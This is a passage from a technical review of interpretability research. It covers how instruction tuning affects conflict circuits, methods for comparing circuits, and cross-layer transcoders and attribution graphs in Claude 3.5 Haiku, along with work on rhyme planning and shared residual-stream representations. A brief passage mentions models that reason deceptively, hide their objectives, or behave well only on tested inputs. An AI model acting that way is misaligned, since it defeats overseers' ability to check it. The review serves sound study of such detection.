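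The role index doesn't account for the change in behaviour. The instruct models followed the short prompts 41 to 50 points less often than the base models, but the average index moved by less than 0.05 in every family, and in one it moved very slightly towards context. The index can't detect changes in strength, so stronger memory heads or weaker context heads could explain the drop. The ablations show that the heads matter in both versions of a model, but not that changes in these heads caused the difference in behaviour.

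Pandere and colleagues argue that, because tuning preserves the circuit, researchers can develop tools such as head steering, pruning, and probing on a base model and then use them on its instruct version. This would let safety researchers work on open base models and still learn about the deployed ones. But Pandere and colleagues inferred this from the overlaps and did not test it. As Hanna and colleagues had warned, circuits can share many components and still not be interchangeable. Even if the same heads remain important, the right strength for an intervention may change. Ablating context heads lowered the rate by 0.83 in base Gemma and by 0.34 in the instruct version. A direct test would choose the heads and the strength on the base model alone, then apply both to the instruct model within its chat template.

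### Which layers tuning changes

Most of the important conflict heads are in the upper half of the network, both before and after tuning. Their median layer moved from 24 to 22 in Llama (28 layers) and from 32 to 31 in Qwen (36 layers), and stayed at 28 in Gemma (34 layers). Pandere and colleagues contrast this with *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which they cite as showing that instruction tuning mainly changes the lower and middle layers. They conclude that tuning reweights the late conflict heads without moving them.

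The earlier study reports two different patterns. Wu and colleagues compared Llama-7B with Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with its instruct version. For each attention head, they used the query and key weights to list pairs of related words that the head tends to connect. They then compared each head's top 100 pairs before and after tuning. By this measure, heads in higher layers changed more.

The lower layers stand out only for verbs common in instructions. The researchers compared 45 of these verbs, such as "write" and "classify", with 3,000 ordinary verbs. For each verb, they took the heads whose number of pairs with that verb had changed and calculated the share that had gained pairs. In the first eight layers of the Llama models, this share averaged 66% for instruction verbs and 50% for ordinary ones. The difference was smaller in layers 9 to 16 and not statistically significant. In the last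 eight layers, the share was slightly lower for instruction verbs, at 43% against 49%. Mistral also had a significant difference only in its first eight layers.

So there was little conflict to resolve. Tuning could strengthen responses to instruction verbs in early layers and still change late heads substantially. But the method is less reliable in late layers because it matches a head's weights against word embeddings. A late head reads a residual stream that many earlier components have added to, so its word pairs may describe its real input poorly. The study also did not ablate these heads.

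Instruction tuning changed the MLP layers only slightly. Wu and colleagues extracted the main directions in the MLP weights and had ChatGPT describe the words closest to each. After tuning, the share of directions useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share useful for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The balance between grammar, word structure and meaning did not change significantly. Using gradients, they also found that instruction words had a more sustained influence on the reply in Vicuna than in Llama-7B, and that this influence was greater when Vicuna did what the user wanted.

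Instruction tuning does seem to change the location of some heads. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) looked for function-vector heads using prompts that contained either written instructions or solved examples. In the base models, the heads specific to instructions were on average several layers deeper than the heads for examples. In the tuned models, the two groups were at almost the same depth. The models included Llama-3.2-3B, which also appears in the conflict study. So even though conflict heads stay in place after tuning, heads for other functions may not, particularly functions closely tied to instructions.

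### Comparisons that depend on the method

The problem with cutoffs is more general. Sheng and Fu compared two versions of their proof model, one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. The top ten attention heads had an overlap of 0.67, which would count as high in the decision table for gating, but breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

They also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.16, almost the same as the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random in proportion to their scores, so this comparison gives little evidence of a shared circuit. A high overlap can also be mostly due to chance. When the researchers repeated a search in the same model, the overlap was 0.78 to 0.80, but random lists of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77 because the selected groups made up most of the available ones, and any two lists had to share many of them.

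Neither problem is likely to explain the head overlaps in the conflict study. Gradient scores rarely tie exactly, and ten heads are a small share of the hundreds in each model. Drawing the random lists only from the upper half of the network would be a fairer control, but the overlap expected by chance would still be small. The edge results depend more on these choices, as the different cutoffs show. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers always report what kind of circuit they extracted, how they scored its parts, where they set the cutoff, how they broke ties, and which random baseline they used.

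### When two interpretations are equivalent

Even a perfect list of components wouldn't show whether two models use the same algorithm, because different heads could carry out the same steps and the same heads could carry out different steps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't compare components. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

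No one can list every model that uses a given algorithm, so the Congruity method creates a sample. It takes a model whose circuit is known and alters components outside the circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether the altered model's internal representations are closer to those of the original model or to those of the other model being compared, allowing for linear transformations between them.

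Suppose we compare models A and B over 100 rounds. Each round makes one comparison with a variant of A and one with a variant of B. A comparison scores 1 if the variant is closer to its own parent and 0 otherwise. If s is the total and n the number of rounds, the result is

1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so the total is about 100 and the result is about 1. If every variant is closer to its own parent, the total is 200 and the result is 0.

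Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list and others looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01. On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier circuit studies had also found different mechanisms in the two families. Pythia models of different sizes scored high with each other, even though the larger ones use more components.

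In principle, the same test could show whether the conflict circuits in a base model and its instruct version implement the same algorithm, including for Qwen, where the overlap is least clear. It would depend on first finding each circuit correctly. A tuned model also inherits most of its representations from its base model, so the two models' representations might look alike even if tuning had changed a small but important step. Researchers would need to check the test on tuned models with known changes before relying on it.

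### Explaining the change itself

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should explain the change in behaviour between two models directly, instead of explaining each model separately and comparing the explanations. They list ten requirements for such an explanation. Among other things, it should use the same measurements on both models, hold up when prompts or training seeds vary, and make causal claims that an intervention can test. It should also separate the effect of a particular kind of training from the effects of further training in general.

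In their main example, the researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on bad medical advice. The resulting model recommended urgent care significantly less often on 93 prompts that described emergencies. As a placebo, they trained a model with the same settings on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. The drop was therefore caused by the content of the advice rather than by fine-tuning on medical text as such.

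The conflict study has no equivalent control, such as a base model trained further on ordinary text for about as long as instruction tuning lasts and then given the same falsehoods. If that model also became less likely to follow one-sentence claims, the change would have less to do with instructions than it seems.

Ciaperoni and colleagues then patched activations between the two versions of their model. The versions differed most in the last three layers, so they replaced the harmful model's state at the third-to-last layer with the original model's state for each generated token. This raised the harmful model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Patching in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. Patching an early layer had no significant effect.

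These results show that the difference in behaviour passes through the late residual stream, but not that it begins there, since patching a late state also carries over changes from earlier layers. A similar experiment on the conflict circuit would patch only the outputs of the context and memory heads from a base model into its instruct version. If the instruct model then followed short falsehoods as often as the base model does, the change would have to pass through those heads. Pandere and colleagues leave cross-model patching to future work.

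## Two-step factual recall in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The circuits described so far consist mainly of attention heads, but models also use facts that aren't in the prompt. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers "Austin". The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

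*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both routes. Its method, which comes from the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), describes circuits in terms of features rather than heads.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Path expansion, which worked for attention-only models, can't handle MLP layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) addressed this with transcoders. A transcoder is a network that learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It is wider than the MLP layer, but few of its units are active at a time. Each unit is a feature with an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The feature's activation depends on how closely the residual stream matches the encoder vector, and it determines how much of the decoder vector the feature adds to the output.

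Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the same activations they read, so they describe the model's state at one point. A transcoder can replace a layer because it imitates the layer's computation.

With a separate transcoder for every layer, a concept that several layers reinforce appears as a chain of near-copies. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. They avoided such chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

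a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k D_{k→ℓ} a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ holds the feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP output. E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices. JumpReLU leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the estimates plus a penalty on active features.

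Haiku's transcoder has 30 million features across all layers, with an average of 235 active per token. The researchers trained it on Haiku, so its features come from the tuned model rather than a base model.

### Replacement models and error nodes

A replacement model uses the transcoder's estimates in place of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested how often its most likely next token matched the original model's. For a small research model with 18 layers and a transcoder of 10 million features, the two agreed on about 50% of prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

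The 50% match rate is not Haiku's. Haiku's replacement model may well match the original less often, because the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Haiku's largest transcoder and about 11.5% for the small model's.

Errors build up when each layer works from the previous layer's imperfect estimate. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a particular prompt. They run the original model, record the gap between each MLP output and its estimate, and add the gap back as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation. The local model then gives exactly the same logits as Haiku. This match is not evidence that the features explain anything, because the error nodes would make up the difference even if the transcoder were terrible.

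### One edge in an attribution graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a later feature t has the weight

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of the source. The second factor is fixed for a given prompt:

w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ e_tᵀ J_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}

The vector d_{s,ℓ} is what the source writes at layer ℓ per unit of activation, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J_ℓ is the frozen linear map that carries a vector from the source's position to the target's. The sum covers every layer the source writes to before the target reads.

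Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a "Texas" feature in layer 5 is active at the word "Dallas", and a "say Austin" feature in layer 8 reads the stream at "is". The Texas feature's decoder vectors are (0.2, 0.1) for layer 5, (0.3, 0) for layer 6 and (0.1, 0.1) for layer 7, which add up to (0.6, 0.2). In layer 8, an attention head at "is" puts 0.4 of its attention on "Dallas" and copies this vector to "is" scaled by 0.4, giving (0.24, 0.08). The "say Austin" feature's encoder vector is (1, −0.5), so the dot product is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.2. The Texas feature has an activation of 3, so the edge weight between the two features is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

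The target might have these inputs:

| Source | Activation | Fixed weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 3 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 2 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| "Dallas" feature, directly | 5 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Error node | – | – | 0.2 |

The edges sum to 1.8, which is the value of the "say Austin" feature before JumpReLU. If its threshold is 1, the feature is active. Changing the Texas activation from 3 to −3 makes its edge −0.6 and lowers the sum to 0.6, which is below the threshold, so "say Austin" switches off. Researchers can test such predictions in Haiku itself.

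As in the 2021 mathematical framework, freezing the attention patterns gives linear paths, but these now run between features. A path directly along the residual stream has a virtual weight, and a path between positions goes through the OV circuits of attention heads. The transcoder is new and confines the nonlinearity of the MLP layers to the features' thresholds. The graph omits the QK circuits because the attention patterns are frozen.

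### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the size of each edge without its sign and scale the inputs of every node to sum to one. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. A feature that supplies half the input of "say Austin", which in turn supplies 0.6 of the input of the "Austin" logit, has an influence of 0.3 along that path. Pruning removes whatever has little influence on the output. It typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

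The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes. The researchers read text samples that activate each feature, label the feature, and group features with similar roles into supernodes by hand. Automatic clustering could not produce all the groupings they needed. For example, on a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. All three matter only because the word starts with D, so they form one supernode.

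Grouping features into supernodes partly makes up for features that are too specific. When Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. Supernodes with the same label on two prompts may therefore contain different features, which makes it hard to tell how far a circuit generalises.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the simplified graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin". Alongside this two-step route, the graph has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

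Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting one group of features at a time in the original model, clamping the features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and Haiku then named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and left Texas largely unchanged. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group led Haiku to give completions that weren't capitals.

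Some of these effects on other features are less informative than they look, because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, and the direct effects below that layer agree with the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in Haiku's answer as the most important evidence.

In their best test of the Texas step, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could make a model lose the right answer, but few would make it name the capital of the substituted state. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the direct connection to Austin was still available. The two-step route can therefore outweigh the direct one, at least when researchers intervene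 strongly on its features. Some places that aren't US states needed stronger activation to change the answer.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, repeated the experiment on the base model Gemma-2-2B. Their graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features. They ran short related prompts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and sorted the features by where they were active instead of grouping them by hand. This put 458 features into eight groups, including one for Texas. The Texas group suggests that the intermediate step doesn't depend on instruction tuning.

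They then swapped every state for every other. The answer changed to the intended capital on 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. But a swap counted as a success if any combination of city, state and capital features worked, including the capital features alone. Changing those could redirect the answer without any intermediate step, so the 72.8% is weaker evidence of two-step recall than the California swap. Success also varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 18.9% for painters' first names.

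### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, a figure based on their own judgement rather than a fixed test. The published cases, including Dallas, are the successes, and each covers only a small fraction of the mechanism.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that runs entirely through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's input comes from features. On one example prompt in the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

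A high score still doesn't guarantee that the replacement model reaches its output by the same steps as the original, a property called mechanistic faithfulness. A transcoder could reproduce every activation in its training data by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from the Copenhagen prompt. The separate transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, which makes the graph shorter but hides this reinforcement.

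To measure faithfulness, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew with every layer after that. Influence in the graph still predicted how much ablating one feature would change another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Attribution graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a long chain of features needs to be tested separately in the original model.

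### Missing attention circuits

Because the method freezes attention patterns, it also fails to explain why heads attend where they do. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows Sally features at the first mention feeding the "Sally" logit at the end, but not why a head attended to that mention. The 2021 account of induction heads explained that step, and Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could look like a step backward on such prompts. The method suits the Dallas prompt because that prompt depends mainly on recall in the MLP layers.

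Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. If we write each residual stream vector in the attention score x_qᵀ W_QK x_k as a sum of features plus a remainder, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + bias and error terms

Here a_i and f_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and b_j and g_j are the activation and direction of a feature at the attended position. For example, activations of 2 and 3 with a weight of 0.5 between the directions would contribute 3 to the score. The researchers rank the pairs by the size of their contributions to identify which features matched.

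They also had to find which heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traced only between neighbouring layers, where each path passes through at most one head. With this method, the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear, so those attributions may hold only very close to the prompt.

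On the Sally prompt, the important heads matched features that look for any name and ones that look for an aunt's or uncle's name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the heads' keys at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This is still induction, but the heads match a category as well as the repeated word, as Olsson and colleagues had suspected for large models.

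The method also filled in part of the multiple-choice circuit that Lieberum and colleagues studied in Chinchilla. Haiku has features that are active on the correct answer, and the heads that retrieve the letter attend to them. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to option A or C changed Haiku's answer accordingly. Error nodes hide the earlier steps, so it is still unclear how Haiku works out which answer is correct.

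When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads attends to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and another does so if it doesn't. Unexpectedly, Haiku does not seem to recall the colour first and then compare. Changing "yellow" features to "red" in the queries of these heads turned Haiku's "Yes" into "No". The same heads appear to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. The eigenvalues of their QK matrices tend to be positive for the first set and negative for the second, so a test that Elhage and colleagues used on tiny models also works on a production assistant.

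Positions compete for a fixed total of attention, so a head may attend to one word mainly because something lowered the score of another. Kamath and colleagues still have to find such cases by hand. Outside Anthropic, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the shared space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components. Attention is high where the features of a query and a key align in one of these components.

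### A bias towards short circuits

Ameisen and colleagues had treated unfaithfulness as a risk. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, argue that the training objective actively encourages it. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. Each input is +1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect the XORs:

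e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. The network therefore needs two steps, and it can't produce the answer without the second-layer neuron.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced this network perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table of eight first-layer features that wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer preserved both steps.

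The sparsity penalty explains this. Activating another feature in a later layer increases the penalty a lot, but having an active feature write to more layers increases it much less. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together, so writing equally to four layers incurs about √4 = 2 times the penalty of writing to one, not 4 times. A transcoder can therefore reduce the penalty by moving computation into early layers and skipping intermediate features.

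Lange and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the attribution came from the first two layers.

The researchers also compared circuits for the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders showed a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing it changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", even in an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no such feature and made the prediction look like pure memorisation. The researchers say they don't know which account is right, since the intermediate step could be an artefact of using separate transcoders.

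One reader of the post objected that the licence case was a single missed feature, not evidence of a general bias. Lange and colleagues agreed that they needed more cases, but replied that the objective rewards leaving out middle-layer features. Another reader had trained transcoders for Qwen 3 with a penalty applied separately to each layer, the fix Lange and colleagues consider most promising. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

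Later evidence from a larger model is mixed. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base that could distribute 360 active features per token freely across 36 layers. Layer 3 received 13.8, more than its difficulty would suggest, and the last layer only 0.9, which agrees with Lange and colleagues. But the peak was 14.4 in layer 16, so computation had not collapsed into the first layers as it seemed to in GPT-2 small. These counts don't measure whether the circuits are faithful.

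A transcoder that tends to skip intermediate steps is unlikely to add a false one, and the California swap confirmed the Texas step for the Dallas prompt in Haiku itself. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because the bias would produce such an edge even if Haiku always used Texas as an intermediate step.

### Open tools

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers apply the method to open ones. The library *circuit-tracer* computes the attribution graph for a model with ready-made transcoders and displays it in a browser. Users can test the graph by changing feature values. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode and Goodfire published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

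Training the transcoders takes the most computing resources. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that trains them and passes the results to circuit-tracer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, about a million in total. This took 17 hours on eight H100 graphics processors and used 300 million tokens of text. Compression reduced the storage needed for the activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The library still freezes attention when it computes graphs, so the Sally problem remains.

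### Borrowed transcoders

Because of this cost, researchers sometimes use transcoders from a base model on its instruction-tuned version. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B-it writes code. They used transcoders from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 and Lange and colleagues applied to the base model. Features of the resulting graphs helped predict whether a line of code was correct. This result is useful, but it doesn't show that the graphs are accurate, because a classifier can succeed with distorted graphs if the distortion is similar for correct and incorrect code.

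A poor fit is easy to overlook because the error nodes correct for everything the transcoder gets wrong, so the local replacement model still gives the tuned model's exact logits. The mismatch appears only as larger error nodes and lower replacement scores, which researchers would have to compare between the two models.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, provide indirect evidence on how well transcoders transfer. They edited the weights of Gemma-2-2B to change a single fact, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and kept using the original cross-layer transcoder. The median replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on prompts about related, unedited facts. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations did not reverse the drop.

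Editing a fact is a much narrower change than instruction tuning, so the drop may be a different size after tuning. But the transcoder failed precisely where the model had changed, and the same could happen with instruction tuning. The comparison of Gemma-2-9B with its instruct version, described earlier, found similar activations on web text and larger differences on instructions. A borrowed transcoder may therefore work well on a plain sentence about Dallas and badly on a request in a chat template, where the effects of tuning matter most.

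It is safer to train on the tuned model, as Anthropic did for Haiku. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, did this for Gemma-3-4B-it, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a separate transcoder for each of its 34 layers on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and questions about images. But they ran their interventions on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so their results are weaker evidence about the original model than the California swap, which Lindsey and colleagues carried out in Haiku itself.

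### Should researchers aim for full reverse engineering?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues argue against making full reverse engineering the goal. They prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first, and measure whether those methods help. The difficulty of circuit tracing gives their view some support. Reading one graph takes an experienced researcher about two hours, according to a report that Birardi and Paulo cite, and most prompts still yield no satisfying explanation.

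Lange and colleagues define the more ambitious aim as reverse engineering a model's computation for arbitrary prompts. This aim is meant for cases where a model's answers are not enough. They want to know whether a model that solves a mathematics problem really calculates or only matches patterns, and whether its written reasoning reflects its internal computation. A model that has memorised its answers may fail on new problems, and one that reasons deceptively may hide its objectives. A method that skips intermediate steps can't distinguish these cases from honest calculation.

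One reader of Lange and colleagues' post took a position close to the pragmatic one, caring about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues answered that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods, so researchers could predict a model's answers perfectly without knowing which method it uses. This is true, but it matters less if the methods always produce the same behaviour. The harder case is a model that behaves well on every input researchers can think of but would behave differently on some other input.

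Lindsey and colleagues offer the case studies only as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and they think a tool's discoveries are the best measure of its value, as with a microscope. The Dallas graph did well by that standard because it led to a correct prediction about an intervention nobody had yet tried, though it left most of what Haiku computes on the short prompt unexplained.

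## Planned rhymes and shared information in the residual stream

On the Dallas prompt, Haiku uses an intermediate result immediately to choose the next token. The residual stream can also hold information that the model doesn't need until several words later. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

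When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found an important group of features at the line break, before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to write that line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then fed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line.

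The researchers next steered at one token at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating a "green" feature from another poem. The ending changed only when they steered at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so suppressing them elsewhere would have had little effect anyway. But activating "green" could have worked at any position, so its failure elsewhere is better evidence that the model reads the ending from the line break.

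The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, and suppressing them changed the wording to lead up to "habit". Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which suits the new ending but no longer rhymes with the first line.

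They found planned-word features in only about half the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the others, or Haiku may sometimes improvise.

### Planning in models of different sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning in a model. The first, forward planning, requires that an internal representation of a word cause the model to output that word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation cause the model to write a context that suits the word.

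Reading a future word from the activations with a probe meets neither condition. Hanna and Ameisen trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, and the probes did fairly well on some models. But when the researchers replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

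They studied five instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right only if the model is going to write "accountant". Another task described animals leaving a group, and the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number that remained. The table covers "an" and "is", the less common answers, because all the models did well on "a" and "are".

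| Parameters | When "an" is right | When "is" is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | always answers "a" | fails |
| 4 billion | middling | just below chance |
| 8 billion | middling | perfect |
| 14 billion | over 80% correct | perfect |

The small models could do the subtraction but lacked the step that makes the preceding verb agree with the result, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

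In the larger models, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the planned-word features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely where the model had been wrong. When the researchers held all other features fixed, the effects were much weaker. The "accountant" features therefore affect the probability of "an" largely through later features.

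Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and the results were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model found a full rhyme about 60% of the time. Its circuit stores the sound of the rhyme, rather than a particular word, at the end of the first line. Attention heads bring that sound forward when the second line is nearly finished. Replacing the sound features with those from another couplet produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the model does some forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did.

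This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku. Differences in model size, in the tests, or in both may explain why the results differ. Lindsey and colleagues injected whole words and gave examples of adapted lines, but they did not use this measure of how well the wording led to the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features for specific words in the largest Qwen models, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

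Hanna and Ameisen also tested the base versions of the models on the two grammar tasks. The base models were slightly better at "an", while only the instruction-tuned models became good at "is". They suggest that the first task resembles pretraining text and that the second involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasises. Because they compared the models' answers and not their circuits, we can't tell whether tuning added the step from number to verb or strengthened an existing one.

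### Channels between attention heads

Information stored at a line break is useful only if later heads can read it. In *Talking Heads* (2024), Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that heads in different layers pass information to each other through low-rank subspaces, meaning just a few directions of the residual stream. They found this using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple one-dimensional parts, and could predict known connections between heads from the weights alone.

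One of these channels, in GPT-2, is part of the mechanism that stops the model from repeating the wrong name in the indirect-object task. The channel has three dimensions and also marks positions in a list. It becomes crowded when the list is long, which helps explain why the model struggles to recall the right item. Lieberum and colleagues had found a similar three-dimensional space for answer letters in Chinchilla.

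### The J-space

A channel of this kind connects particular heads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a format that many parts of a model share. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some experiments.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. For each layer ℓ they compute

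J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative gives the effect of a small change there on the final layer at the same or a later position. The researchers average over positions and a thousand prompts to find a general tendency rather than the effect in one context. Multiplying by the unembedding gives W_U J_ℓ, which has one row, called a J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

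Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of states that one can build by adding a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space is not a low-rank subspace like the channels in GPT-2, because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions and together they may span the whole residual stream. Any activation is the sum of its nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically explains only a small share of the variance in activations, and never more than 10%. The J-space holds meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

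### Swapping one concept for another

In their main intervention, the researchers swap the amounts of two concepts in the residual stream and leave the rest unchanged. Suppose the stream has three dimensions, the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "ant" is (0, 1, 0). A state of (3, 0.5, 2) would become (0.5, 3, 2).

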